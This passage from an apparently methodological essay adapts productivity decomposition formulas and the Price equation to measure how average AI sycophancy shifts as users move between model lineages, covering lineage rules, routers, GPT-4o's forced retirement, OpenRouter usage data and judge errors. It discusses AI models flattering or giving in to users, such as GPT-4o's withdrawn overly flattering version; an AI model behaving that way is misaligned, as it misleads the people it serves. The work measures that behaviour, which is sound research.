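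The results were more extreme over shorter periods. From 1977 to 1982, when productivity hardly grew, the within term was −9% of the growth in multifactor productivity and the cross term was 116%. For labour productivity weighted by hours, the within term was 122% and the cross term was −127%. Percentages of a small total are hard to interpret, so an AI decomposition should report changes in trait-score points and add percentages only when the total change is large.

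In data on AI use, usage shares and trait scores usually come from separate sources, so an error in one doesn't automatically cause an error in the other. In plant data, hours worked are used to calculate both a plant's weight and its productivity, so an error in hours affects both. AI data lose this advantage if usage shares and trait scores are estimated from the same sample of conversations.

Net entry (entry and exit combined) was between 25% and 31% of growth in all these ten-year calculations, whichever of the two formulas Foster and colleagues used. R has no effect on this total when entrants and leavers have equal shares, because raising R by one point lowers the entry term by the entrants' share and raises the exit term by the leavers' share. In one study of American plants that Foster and colleagues review, entrants had 26% of employment at the end of the decade and leavers had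 28% at the start, so R made little difference. We shouldn't expect the same balance in AI, where a new family may take a quarter of all use while older families shrink without closing. Melitz and Polanec's formula can also give a different net figure even when the shares match, because it uses a separate reference level for each date.

Melitz and Polanec applied all three formulas to Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, a period of rapid growth after market reforms. Of the 4,580 firms in the 2000 data, 1,903 had entered since 1995. Labour productivity rose by about 50 points on a logarithmic scale, which Melitz and Polanec interpret as percentage points.

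| Contribution to growth, 1995–2000 | Surviving firms | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | 34.5 | +9.9 | 6.0 |
| Griliches and Regev | 34.7 | +4.1 | 11.6 |
| Melitz and Polanec | 44.9 | −2.3 | 7.7 |

New firms were less productive than surviving firms in every year, so they pulled the average down. But they were more productive than the average firm of 1995, so two of the formulas attribute part of the growth to them. Melitz and Polanec estimate that the older formulas understate the contribution of surviving firms by about 10 percentage points.

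The gap grew as the comparison period got longer. Between 1995 and 1996, all three formulas put entry between −2.2 and −2.9 points, because one year of growth had not moved the reference levels far apart. Melitz and Polanec call the later discrepancy a bias, which is fair if the aim is to find out how the market would look without the entrants. The older formulas are still correct as comparisons of the entrants with an earlier standard.

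The scale of measurement also made a difference. In an appendix to the preprint of the same article, Melitz and Polanec (2014) repeated their calculation with ordinary productivity figures instead of logarithms. The part of the survivors' growth they credit to shifts in market share rose from 27% to 36% for the full five years, and from 14% to 50% for the first year. Sycophancy can likewise be measured as a percentage or as the logarithm of the odds of giving in, and an analyst should choose between them before seeing the results. One advantage of percentages is that their weighted mean is the rate across all use, if each lineage's test conversations represent its use.

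### A formula for AI

The best default for entry and exit is to compare entering and exiting lineages with continuing ones at the same date. Developers often change their models in the same direction at about the same time, so comparing a new model with last year's market would credit it with improvements that its competitors have also made.

Melitz and Polanec's way of dividing the change among survivors suits AI less well, because their unweighted mean counts a lineage with a handful of users as much as the market leader. If the four-lineage market also contained a continuing lineage with almost no use, whose score fell from 40 to 10, the population mean would barely change. But the change in the unweighted mean would go from −2.0 to −11.3, and the covariance term would rise to about +8.2. The split between the two terms would therefore depend on how many little-used lineages the analyst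 included.

The covariance can also change when no users move. If A and B had kept their earlier proportions of the continuing use, 62.5% and 37.5%, the covariance would still have fallen from 1.25 to 0.25 because their scores moved closer together. So 1.0 of the 1.18 points in that term would have appeared without any sorting. Unlike with the other methods, an analyst could apply this one to two snapshots of the market without linking versions into lineages. This is because it doesn't rely on accurate records of entry and exit, as Foster and colleagues note about the original version by Olley and Pakes.

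The formula by Diewert and Fox, in the volume by Diewert and colleagues, avoids both difficulties. Zeng points out that its entry and exit terms are the same as those of Melitz and Polanec, and prefers it to the other formulas. It divides the survivors' change by averaging the two dates:

K' − K = Σq̄Δz + Σz̄Δq

Here q is a lineage's share of the use that goes to continuing lineages, and a bar marks the average of the values at the two dates. The first sum is the within-lineage term and the second is the sorting term. A's share of continuing use falls from 62.5% to 53.3%, and B's rises from 37.5% to 46.7%. The within-lineage term is 0.579 × (−6) + 0.421 × 2 = −2.63. The sorting term is −0.55, because 9.2% of continuing use shifts from A to B, whose average score is 6 points lower. With entry at +0.73 and exit at −2.75, the total is again −5.2.

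If we reverse the two dates, every contribution keeps its size and changes its sign. The formula with the cross term lacks this property, since its within term changes from −2.4 to +1.7 when we reverse the dates. The property is most useful for comparing two countries or two platforms at one date, because they have no natural order.

Averaging hides the cross term, so the range is worth giving too. With earlier scores for sorting and later shares for the within term, as in the Price equation, sorting among A and B is −0.92 and the within term is −2.27. With later scores and earlier shares, they are −0.18 and −3.0. Sorting is negative either way in this example, but its size depends on the choice.

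The Diewert–Fox formula has a weakness that matters when entry is very large, because it gives the survivors' change full weight however small their share of use. Suppose the surviving lineages have only 10% of use at both dates and their mean score falls from 30 to 20, while the departing and new lineages all score 20. The population mean falls by one point, from 21 to 20. The Diewert–Fox formula gives −10 for the survivors and +9 for exit, which is correct but unhelpful. The formula of Foster and colleagues gives a within term of −1, with entry and exit cancelling out, which most readers would find more sensible.

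The Diewert–Fox formula is therefore a reasonable choice for AI as long as continuing lineages account for most use at both dates. Analysts should publish that proportion with the results and shorten the interval if the proportion falls below about half, though this threshold is a matter of judgement. The formula of Foster and colleagues is a useful check. When the two formulas give entry different signs, as they do for D, analysts should state which comparison they are reporting and include the table of shares and scores so that readers can make the other one.

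## Deciding which models belong to one lineage

In the calculations for the four-lineage market, D counted as a new lineage that arrived as C left. If D is instead C's successor, the same shares and scores give a very different answer, because C and D then form a single lineage that grew from 20% to 25% of use while its score fell from 30 to 16.

The table shows how the Price equation, with the entry and exit terms of Foster and colleagues, splits the change under four ways of drawing the lineages. In the third row, each developer counts as one lineage, and A's developer also made D. In the fourth, each version counts as a separate lineage, and we assume that new versions of both A and B came out between the two dates.

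| How we draw the lineages | Sorting | Within | Entry | Exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is a new lineage | −0.55 | −1.7 | −0.75 | −2.2 | −5.2 |
| D is C's successor | 0 | −5.2 | – | – | −5.2 |
| Each developer is one lineage | −0.3 | −2.7 | – | −2.2 | −5.2 |
| Each version is its own lineage | – | – | −5.2 | 0 | −5.2 |

Reallocation accounts for −3.5 points in the first row and 0 in the second. The second figure is exactly zero only because, in these invented numbers, A's lost share went equally to two lineages whose average score matched A's at both dates. The Diewert–Fox formula gives the same 0 and −5.2, so a better formula doesn't remove the problem. That formula can't be used if each version is its own lineage, because no lineage then continues from one date to the next.

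By choosing which models belong to one lineage, an analyst could therefore decide before collecting any data whether to attribute the fall mostly to use moving to other models or entirely to developers changing them. We can't detect a bad choice from the arithmetic because, as Frank points out, the equation is exact even if we assign descendants to ancestors arbitrarily.

### Five possible rules

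| Unit | Question it suits | Records needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Which release changed the average? | Use of each dated version | Almost every popular model is soon a new entrant |
| Same base model | What happens as developers adapt a model? | Training histories | Merged models and undisclosed histories |
| Same product name or default slot | What happened to people who stayed with a product? | Release notes and default settings by date | Routers, and one model replacing several |
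| Same size tier | Did the small models or the large ones change? | Lists of successors, and use by tier | Tiers appear, combine and disappear |
| Same developer | Did use move between companies? | The maker of each model | Switching among one company's models is hidden |

If lineages are defined by weights, the within-lineage term is close to zero, because a model with fixed weights can change only through its settings. In the spring of 2025, after GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI withdrew a newly deployed version and adjusted the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) for the version that remained, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Under the weights rule, the withdrawal is an exit and the new prompt is a within-lineage change. The rule helps trace a fault to a release, but it is not useful for splitting a year's change in a market where popular models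 are replaced within months.

Researchers who study open models usually follow descent from a base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and trained them further, compressed them or merged them with others. Using the same architecture or code is not enough. A tag on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, can record a model's parent. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used such records to draw family trees from a dataset of 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 descendants, many of them made by other people.

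The base-model rule puts all 147 models in one lineage. If an outside developer fine-tuned IBM's model to be more flattering, the result would count as change within IBM's lineage, even though IBM had done nothing. Models with a common ancestor may also behave differently. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than parent and child, which suggests that people who adapt a model tend to change it in similar directions. However, they compared descriptive records such as licences, languages and tasks, so the result may not hold for sycophancy.

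Training histories are also incomplete. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) sorts 143 models in the Qwen 2.5-7B family into fine-tuned, merged and "other", which includes both untouched base models and models of unknown ancestry. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each fine-tuned model has exactly one parent, which isn't true of merged models, and that no intermediate model is missing, which isn't true if one was never released. Outsiders can't inspect the weights of closed commercial models.

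Product names are easier to follow, but they don't always match descent. ChatGPT's voice mode uses a base model similar to GPT-4o's, yet OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* treats it as a different model, which stayed in service when the text model was retired. Part of the GPT-4o lineage therefore survived if lineages are defined by base model, but not if they are defined by product name. Version numbers can also have gaps. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was never a GPT-5.3 Thinking.

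A size tier is a developer's small, standard or most powerful line of models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it published a list of successors by tier, pairing GPT-4o with the fast model gpt-5-main, o3 with the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking, and the small reasoning model o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. But OpenAI moved old o4-mini conversations to the general GPT-5 instead, according to release notes from the same day quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). So o4-mini had two official successors, depending on whether we go by the list of models or by where its conversations went.

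The developer rule requires the fewest records and avoids most of these disputes. However, when a customer moves from a company's most flattering model to its least flattering one, the switch appears only as change within that company. The rule also requires a convention for open models that one company trains and another adapts.

### When a router chooses the model

In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5 covers several models. A program called a router selects a model for each request based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and whether the user explicitly asks the model to think hard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the company continually trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, and a smaller model takes over when free users reach their usage limit.

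GPT-5's behaviour can therefore change without a new release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement reproduced by Willison that the router was out of action for part of launch day and that GPT-5 seemed "way dumber".

Changes in routing can also alter a product's traits. In OpenAI's test of sycophancy, gpt-5-main scored 5.2% and gpt-5-thinking scored 4.0%. If a router that had sent every conversation to gpt-5-main began sending half of them to gpt-5-thinking, the product's score would fall to 4.6%. This is change within a lineage if the whole product counts as one lineage, but reallocation between lineages if each model counts as its own, even though no user chose to switch models.

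The product is the better main unit here because the developer controls the router and users see a single name. We would need to know what share of conversations went to each model to separate the effects of routing from those of retraining, and only the company has that data.

### Models with several ancestors, or none

A merged model has several parents, and a model that a new company trains from scratch has none. Borgstede (2025) notes in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* that the usual Price equation links each descendant to exactly one parent. Frank allows fractions of a descendant to be assigned to several ancestors.

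Suppose that D's makers built it by averaging the weights of a model from A and a model from C. If we assign half of D's use to each parent, A's lineage has 52.5% of later use and C's has 12.5%. Sorting is then −1.25 and within-lineage change is −3.95. If we assign three quarters of D's use to C instead, sorting is −0.625 and within-lineage change is −4.575.

Neither fraction is obviously correct. The makers may know how much of each parent's weights they used, but a parent that supplied half the weights may not have supplied half the sycophancy. The same difficulty arises with human culture. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, applies the equation to singers who each learn from five others, and notes that the calculation requires full information about who influenced whom and how strongly.

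Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, extended the equation to any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, with the ordinary version as a special case. They start by counting the links between each ancestor and each descendant. A merged model can have two or more links to earlier models, and a wholly new one can have zero. Biologists need the zero case for immigrants, which join a population without descending from its earlier members.

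Frank gives a simpler formula for that case. Let n again be the new lineages' combined share of later use, and N their mean score:

ΔZ = (1 − n)(S + T) + n(N − Z)

S and T are the ordinary sorting and within-lineage terms, calculated only from later use that has an ancestor. If D has no ancestor, n is 0.25 and the last part is 0.25 × (16 − 19) = −0.75, which equals the entry term in Foster and colleagues' formula. Multiplying S and T by 0.75 gives a sorting part of −2.75 and a within-lineage part of −1.7. The sorting part equals the sum of Foster and colleagues' sorting and exit terms, because C counts as an ancestor that left no descendants.

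Borgstede also gives a version with partial ancestry, in which two parents can have weights of 0.5 each. It is less suitable for new arrivals, because a descendant with no links has a predicted score of zero, so its entire score counts as change. Using a reference level of zero for entry has the same fault. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's approach is better for a market with new companies, but we still have to decide which links exist.

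### When the supplier moves the users

The replacement of GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to decide which models belong to one lineage. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini for signed-in users. According to the release notes Willison quotes, old conversations would open in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI gave no notice period, but developers could still use the old models through the API.

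Many users objected, and the next day Altman promised to let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o while the company watched how much they used it. By 12 August, the model was available by default to everyone on a paid plan. VentureBeat lists these plans as Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu in *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure counts all users, the share was higher among those who could choose it. The company said Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in their custom GPTs, which are assistants configured for particular purposes.

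The switch probably made a large difference to the behaviour people met. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to elicit flattery, GPT-4o scored 14.5% for sycophancy and gpt-5-main scored 5.2%. In early tests on real traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

The August change is mostly entry if GPT-4o and GPT-5 are separate lineages, since GPT-5 had no earlier share, but it is within-lineage change if the lineage is ChatGPT's default slot. The default-slot rule describes free users better, because they kept opening the same product and OpenAI chose which model it ran. It describes paying subscribers less well after 12 August, because they could then choose between the two models. If each model counts as its own lineage, movement between them is sorting.

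The best solution is to report **forced migration** as a separate line. It covers use that moved because a supplier withdrew a model and users could not keep it in the same product. For each such move, let m be the share of all use that the supplier transferred:

Forced migration = Σm(score of replacement − score of withdrawn model)

This line should not be added to the total again, because it is already part of the within-lineage term when the replacement belongs to the same lineage, and part of reallocation when it doesn't. For example, if a phone maker replaced one company's assistant with another's, that would be forced migration between lineages.

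The following example uses OpenAI's two sycophancy scores with invented shares of use. Suppose everyone on a platform used GPT-4o, the supplier moved them all to gpt-5-main, and people then moved 5% of use back to GPT-4o.

| Stage | Mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses GPT-4o | 14.5 | – |
| The supplier moves everyone | 5.2 | −9.3 |
| Users return 5% of use to GPT-4o | 5.7 | +0.5 |

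Comparing the first and last stages would show only a fall of 8.8 points. The separate line shows that the supplier's decision lowered the mean by 9.3 points, while the users' own choices raised it slightly. Separating the two effects requires a measurement between the switch and the restoration, which in the real case were only days apart.

By February 2026, little GPT-4o use remained. If it made up 0.1% of all use and the old and new models still differed by 9.3 points, moving the remaining users to the new model changed the mean by only about 0.01 points.

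Forced migration is harder to measure when suppliers give notice. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced that o3 would leave ChatGPT in 90 days and GPT-4.5 in 30. People who switch during the notice period appear to do so by choice, though many would have stayed if the old model had remained available. It is also unclear whether a switch is forced when a new model becomes the default but the old one remains available, since some people never open the model menu. Analysts should count only withdrawals as forced, and list notice periods and changes of default beside the figure.

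Users' resistance can also affect later versions. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and controls for warmth. If those versions became more flattering as a result, the change would count as within-lineage, even though the pressure came from users.

### Fixing the rule in advance

Analysts should choose the rule for assigning models to lineages before they see the results. They should publish a list of each version's predecessor or predecessors, with the evidence for each link, and explain how they treat routers, merged models and models that return after withdrawal. Otherwise, companies' naming habits can determine the result. A company that keeps a brand for years will seem to improve its models, while one that renames every release will seem to launch new ones.

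For consumer assistants, a sensible main rule is to treat the successive default models in a product as one lineage, and to use the developer's list of successors for other models. Where a developer's documents disagree, as they did over o4-mini, the conversations are a better guide because the aim is to describe what users encountered. For open models that many companies adapt, grouping models by their base model is more informative, if the ancestry records cover most of the models' usage.

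An analysis should use at least one other rule alongside the main one, and the developer rule is usually the easiest to add. In the third row of the table at the start of this section, A's developer contributed −3.4 points to the within-lineage term. Applying the equation again within that company, as Price did for groups within groups, splits this into −2.4 from changes to family A and −1.0 from launching D, which scored 4 points lower than A had earlier. Readers interested in competition between companies can use the −3.4, and those interested in retraining can use the −2.4.

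If two reasonable rules give very different answers, both should appear in the headline result.

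## Finding usage shares in published data

Once we have decided which models belong to each lineage, we need to know how much people used them. The calculation requires:

- the use of each version at two or more dates
- the same unit of use throughout
- the total, including models too small to be listed by name
- the dates when suppliers withdrew models or changed defaults

We need usage shares for each model version because each version has its own trait score. Suppose a developer has 30% of the market and sells one model that scores 5 and another that scores 25. Its contribution to the population mean could be from 1.5 to 7.5 points, depending on how its customers divide their use between the two models.

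No public source meets all four requirements for the whole market. The most detailed records come from OpenRouter, the marketplace that Demirer and colleagues studied, but those records cover only its own traffic.

### OpenRouter's records

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Most of its results on individual models use weekly totals from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, when the platform offered more than 300 models. The record of each request included its time, the model, the company that ran the model and the number of tokens. The researchers had no access to the text of prompts or replies, so their data show which models people used but not how those models behaved.

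Less information is available about tasks. OpenRouter's software labelled about 0.25% of prompts and replies by subject, and consistent labels begin only in May 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues add that the sample includes only customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount, so price-conscious customers may be overrepresented.

The study found that open-weight models from Chinese developers accounted for as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13% over the year. Suppose these models all scored 10 points higher than the rest of the market and no model's score changed. A rise from 1.2% to 30% of use would then add 2.9 points to the population mean.

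OpenRouter also publishes a dataset that suits the calculation better than the study's charts. It gives daily token counts from 1 January 2025 for the 50 most-used public models and combines all the others in one row, so we can calculate each listed model's share of the platform's total. When a model drops out of the top 50, its tokens move into the combined row, so it seems to vanish even if many people still use it. Analysts should count a model as an exit only if its supplier has withdrawn it.

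Model names in the data aren't always precise enough to identify a version. In OpenRouter's ranking from about November 2025, one entry was "claude-4.5-sonnet-20250929", which includes a release date, and another was "gemini-2.5-flash". We can't tell from the second name whether the developer changed the model behind it.

Some models have no known developer. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (陈, 2026) reported that a model called Space Bunny Alpha reached third place in less than a week in September 2026, with nearly 14 trillion tokens, about as many as the 14.2 trillion it gave for American models. Some testers suspected that the Chinese company MiniMax had made it, but neither MiniMax nor OpenRouter had confirmed this. Without knowing the developer, we can't say whether the model started a new lineage or was the next version in an existing one.

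The newest figures come from Yicai, a Chinese business news service that reports OpenRouter's ranking each week. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) covers the first week in the table below. Two articles by the reporter Liu Xiaojie cover the others: *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* (刘, 2026) the second week, and *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (刘, 2026) the third. The model in the table, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, was the most used in all three weeks.

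| Week ending | All tokens | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 November 2026 | 210 trillion | 65 trillion | 31% |
| 29 November 2026 | 252 trillion | 100 trillion | 40% |
| 6 December 2026 | 235 trillion | 85.9 trillion | 37% |

One model's share rose by nine percentage points in a week and then fell by three. A decomposition that compared two single weeks could therefore produce quite different results depending on the weeks chosen. Averaging usage over about a month at each date would make the result steadier.

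The same reports show why we need to know the total. In the week ending 6 December, the seven Chinese models in the top ten had 57.6% of all tokens and the three American ones had 9%. 刘 calculates from this that Chinese use was 6.4 times American use among the leading models. But this ratio leaves out models outside the top ten, which had a third of all tokens. The top ten also changes, so a country's total can rise because one of its models has moved from eleventh place to tenth.

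### How much of the market OpenRouter covers

OpenRouter's data cover only part of the market. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge this in their section on limitations, where they note that the data exclude enterprise use, locally hosted models and companies' internal systems. Yicai Global also lists developers' own APIs and consumer apps among the missing traffic, so the data omit ChatGPT conversations and the tokens that a company buys under a direct contract with Anthropic. Aubakirova and colleagues also call OpenRouter "a representative lens on large-scale LLM usage dynamics" because of its global scale and diversity, but their section on limitations is more accurate, since a very large sample can still be unrepresentative.

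The available figures suggest that OpenRouter doesn't carry the same fraction of every developer's traffic, so the missing traffic probably distorts the usage shares. According to a16z's *State of AI*, which announced the study, OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, while OpenRouter as a whole had only recently passed 1 trillion. In OpenRouter's ranking from about November, OpenAI's models handled 533 billion tokens in a week, or 76 billion a day. OpenRouter's traffic for these models was therefore less than 1% of OpenAI's own API traffic, which doesn't include ChatGPT.

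In the same ranking, xAI had 1.6 trillion tokens, three times as many as OpenAI. If OpenRouter carried the same fraction of each company's API traffic, xAI's API would have had three times as much traffic as OpenAI's. That is hard to believe, particularly since xAI was offering a popular model for free during part of this period. A marketplace is also most useful to customers who want to compare or combine models, since someone who has already settled on OpenAI can buy from it directly.

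A single customer can also distort the figures. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute a jump in one measure of activity in May 2025 largely to one large account. In an average weighted by tokens, that customer's preferences would count as those of a large part of the market.

Three of the study's five authors worked for OpenRouter, and the other two worked for a16z, a venture capital firm that had invested in it, so they had an interest in presenting the platform as a good guide to the industry. This doesn't make the token counts wrong, but it is a reason to be sceptical of the claim, which the study doesn't test, that they represent the market.

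Lisk (2026) used OpenRouter's weekly data to estimate how readily customers switch between models. The estimate needed an assumption about the "outside option", meaning customers who choose none of the models in the data. Lisk tried several values near the original assumption and still found that customers switched far more readily among open models, or among proprietary models, than between the two groups. Lisk limits this conclusion to the market that OpenRouter serves. Anyone using the same data for a decomposition should likewise describe the result as the average behaviour of models used through OpenRouter, because this narrower claim is easier to defend.

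### Tokens, requests, users or spending

Even on a single platform, the unit of use can change a developer's share. In the week ending 6 December 2026, two DeepSeek models had 42.2% of OpenRouter's tokens, but all DeepSeek models combined had 30.6% of text requests. The four leading American developers had 46.9% of requests, slightly more than the 43.9% of the four leading Chinese developers. The token ranking alone would suggest that American models were far behind.

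Tokens and requests diverge because some requests are much longer than others. By 刘 and 刘's totals, OpenRouter's average request that week was about 29,000 tokens long, up from about 5,600 a year earlier. Requests grew roughly sevenfold over the year, while tokens grew about 38-fold.

Agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps, often send the model the history of the task at every step, so their requests can be very long. Aubakirova and colleagues found that in 2025 programming requests routinely contained more than 20,000 tokens of input, while the average request contained about 6,000.

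Suppose one person asks an assistant ten questions, and each exchange uses 500 tokens. Another person has an agent repair a program, which takes 50 requests of 20,000 tokens each.

| | Questions | Agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Requests | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Tokens | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 |

Suppose two people ask questions of different models, and the second person then starts using theirs to repair a program. That model's token count would rise sharply without it gaining a user, and an average weighted by tokens would mostly describe that model. This weighting could suit a trait such as cheating on programming tasks, but it would poorly measure how often people meet flattery.

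Models that reason at length before answering also get larger usage shares, because OpenRouter includes their reasoning text in its token counts. Analysts can at least filter its dataset by request length and recalculate the shares without the longest requests, to see how much those requests affect the result.

Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. OpenRouter warns that counts from different providers aren't directly comparable because each uses its own. Suppose lineages A and B process the same amount of text, but A's new tokenizer splits it into 20% more tokens. A's share of tokens would rise from 50% to 54.5%. If A scored 20 and B scored 10, the sorting term would be about +0.5 points, even though no users had switched lineages.

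Measuring shares by spending avoids this problem but gives expensive models more weight. In April 2026, Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first by estimated spending, at $25 million a month, but about fourth by tokens. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on 30 November, for the first time that year. In the week that began that day, Google had 17.6% of text requests and Anthropic had no more than 7.9%. These figures suggest that Anthropic's customers paid considerably more per request.

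Shares of spending also change when prices change. According to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026), paid tokens grew 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, while spending grew only 7.6-fold because the average price fell by 83%. The article gives no source for its data, and the figures exclude free models and customers who used their own accounts with developers.

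This difference can determine whether a lineage appears to gain or lose share. Suppose a lineage's tokens grew 20-fold over the same period while its price halved, so spending on it grew tenfold. Its relative growth is 20/44 = 0.45 by tokens, a loss of more than half its share, but 10/7.6 = 1.3 by spending, a gain of about a third. If the lineage was unusually sycophantic, the change in its share would have lowered the population's mean sycophancy when weighted by tokens and raised it when weighted by spending.

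The unit of usage should match the trait score. If the score is the percentage of conversations in which a model gives in to a false claim, the best weight is the number of conversations. Requests are the nearest unit in OpenRouter's published figures, though one conversation can contain many. User counts are better for estimating how many people encounter a behaviour at all, but someone who uses three assistants must either be counted three times or be assigned to one. Spending suits questions about the market's revenue but has little to do with how often people encounter a trait.

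The downloadable data by version are in tokens, while the ranking by requests ranks only developers. A compromise is to use tokens to divide each developer's use among its versions, then scale the developer's total to its share of requests. This assumes that all of a developer's versions receive requests of similar length, which is doubtful when one is a small chat model and another is built for programming. The method is therefore best used as a check on the token-based result. If the sorting term changes sign between the two results, the data don't support a conclusion about its direction.

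### Looking beyond OpenRouter

Usage shares for consumer apps have to come from other sources, which can reverse the ranking. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports survey data on people's primary assistant. The table compares its figures with OpenRouter's ranking from about November 2025.

| Developer | Share of primary assistants | Share of OpenRouter tokens |
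|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 58% | 9.5% |
| Google | 25% | 19.6% |

OpenAI had more than twice Google's share in the survey but less than half of Google's share on OpenRouter. If OpenAI's models scored 10 for sycophancy and Google's scored 20, the average across the two companies would be 13.0 with the survey's weights and 16.7 with OpenRouter's. Both averages are valid, because the survey covers consumers' main assistants while OpenRouter's data covers text that passed through a marketplace for software developers. But an analyst who used the survey for the earlier date and OpenRouter for the later one would find a rise of 3.7 points even if neither the models nor their usage had changed.

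The survey also names products rather than versions, so we would have to assume that most people used the default model. Developers know each version's actual share of use, but they rarely publish it. One exception is OpenAI's January 2026 figure for the remaining users of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* and Anthropic's economic index reports describe how people use each company's products. A report on ChatGPT alone can't give its market share, because that also depends on how much people use other products. Such reports would be most useful if several companies published usage by version for the same month and in the same unit.

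Download counts exist for open-weight models, but they are a poor measure of use. One download may serve a hobbyist who tries the model once or a company that runs it for a million customers. Closed models such as Claude have no public downloads, so we can't use download counts to compare their use with that of open models.

Web-traffic estimates can compare visits to ChatGPT's and Gemini's websites, but they don't show which version answered or how many questions people asked. They also omit API use and can miss people who use a phone app. A business survey can show which suppliers firms use, but if it counts each firm once, a firm with five users gets the same weight as one with fifty thousand.

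Card-spending data show how much each firm pays a developer such as OpenAI, but not which model the firm's employees used. The Ramp figures that Fortune reported separate frontier models from the rest, but they group several developers' models together and cover only Ramp's customers.

| Source | Dates | Unit | Finest detail | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025, weekly | Tokens | Individual models, mostly in charts | Use outside OpenRouter |
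| OpenRouter's dataset | From 1 January 2025, daily | Tokens | Top 50 models, plus all others combined | Use outside OpenRouter |
| Request ranking, from 刘 | Week ending 6 December 2026 | Requests | Developers | Use by version |
| Spending totals, from EconoTimes | Weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026 | Dollars | Whole platform | Free use, and use by version |
| Consumer survey | Published in 2026 | Primary assistants | Products | Versions and amount of use |
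| Ramp, from Fortune | August to September 2026 | Share of usage | Frontier models as a group | Separate developers |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o statement | January 2026 | Daily users | One version | All other versions |
| Company usage reports | Vary by report | Vary by company | One company's products | The rest of the market |
| Download counts | Vary by site | Downloads | Open-weight models | Closed models and actual use |
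| Web-traffic estimates | Vary by publisher | Visits | Websites | Versions, apps and API use |
| Business surveys | Vary by survey | Usually firms | Suppliers | Versions and amount of use |

Shares from different rows should not be mixed in one calculation. Separate decompositions for consumers, businesses and OpenRouter's customers are safer, each using the same source at both dates. Combining the groups would require estimating how much use each accounts for, in a common unit.

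OpenRouter's dataset comes closest to meeting the requirements because it reports usage by model at regular intervals, along with total usage. It doesn't record when suppliers withdrew models or changed defaults, so analysts have to compile those dates from release notes. For each version, they should note when it became the default, when the supplier announced its withdrawal, when access ended and which customers could keep using it.

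The exact days are important. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it for paying customers within the same month, so in monthly data the model would seem only to have lost some users.

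## Scoring the same trait in every model version

The analysis requires trait scores as well as usage shares. The scores must all come from one fixed test, run with the same scoring method and settings. The test must cover every version in use at either date, including versions that developers have since withdrawn.

Testing errors affect the two terms differently. Let e be the error in a lineage's score, meaning the measured score minus the true one. The Price equation splits the error in the same way as it splits the trait:

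Error in the sorting term = ΣΔs·e

Error in the within-lineage term = Σs'Δe

A scoring error distorts the sorting term if it differs between lineages but stays constant over time, and the within-lineage term if it changes over time. The table applies both kinds of error to the invented two-family market used to derive the equation. Most current tests use a **judge**, a second language model that scores the replies, and in this example the errors come from the judge.

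| | Family A | Family B | Sorting | Within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate scores | 20 → 14 | 10 → 12 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| New judge adds 3 points to every later score | 20 → 17 | 10 → 15 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Judge adds 4 points to B at both dates | 20 → 14 | 14 → 16 | −0.6 | −2 | −2.6 |

Developers made their models less sycophantic on balance, but the second row makes it look as if they made them more so. The third row understates the importance of the movement of users.

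### The broadest comparison of sycophancy

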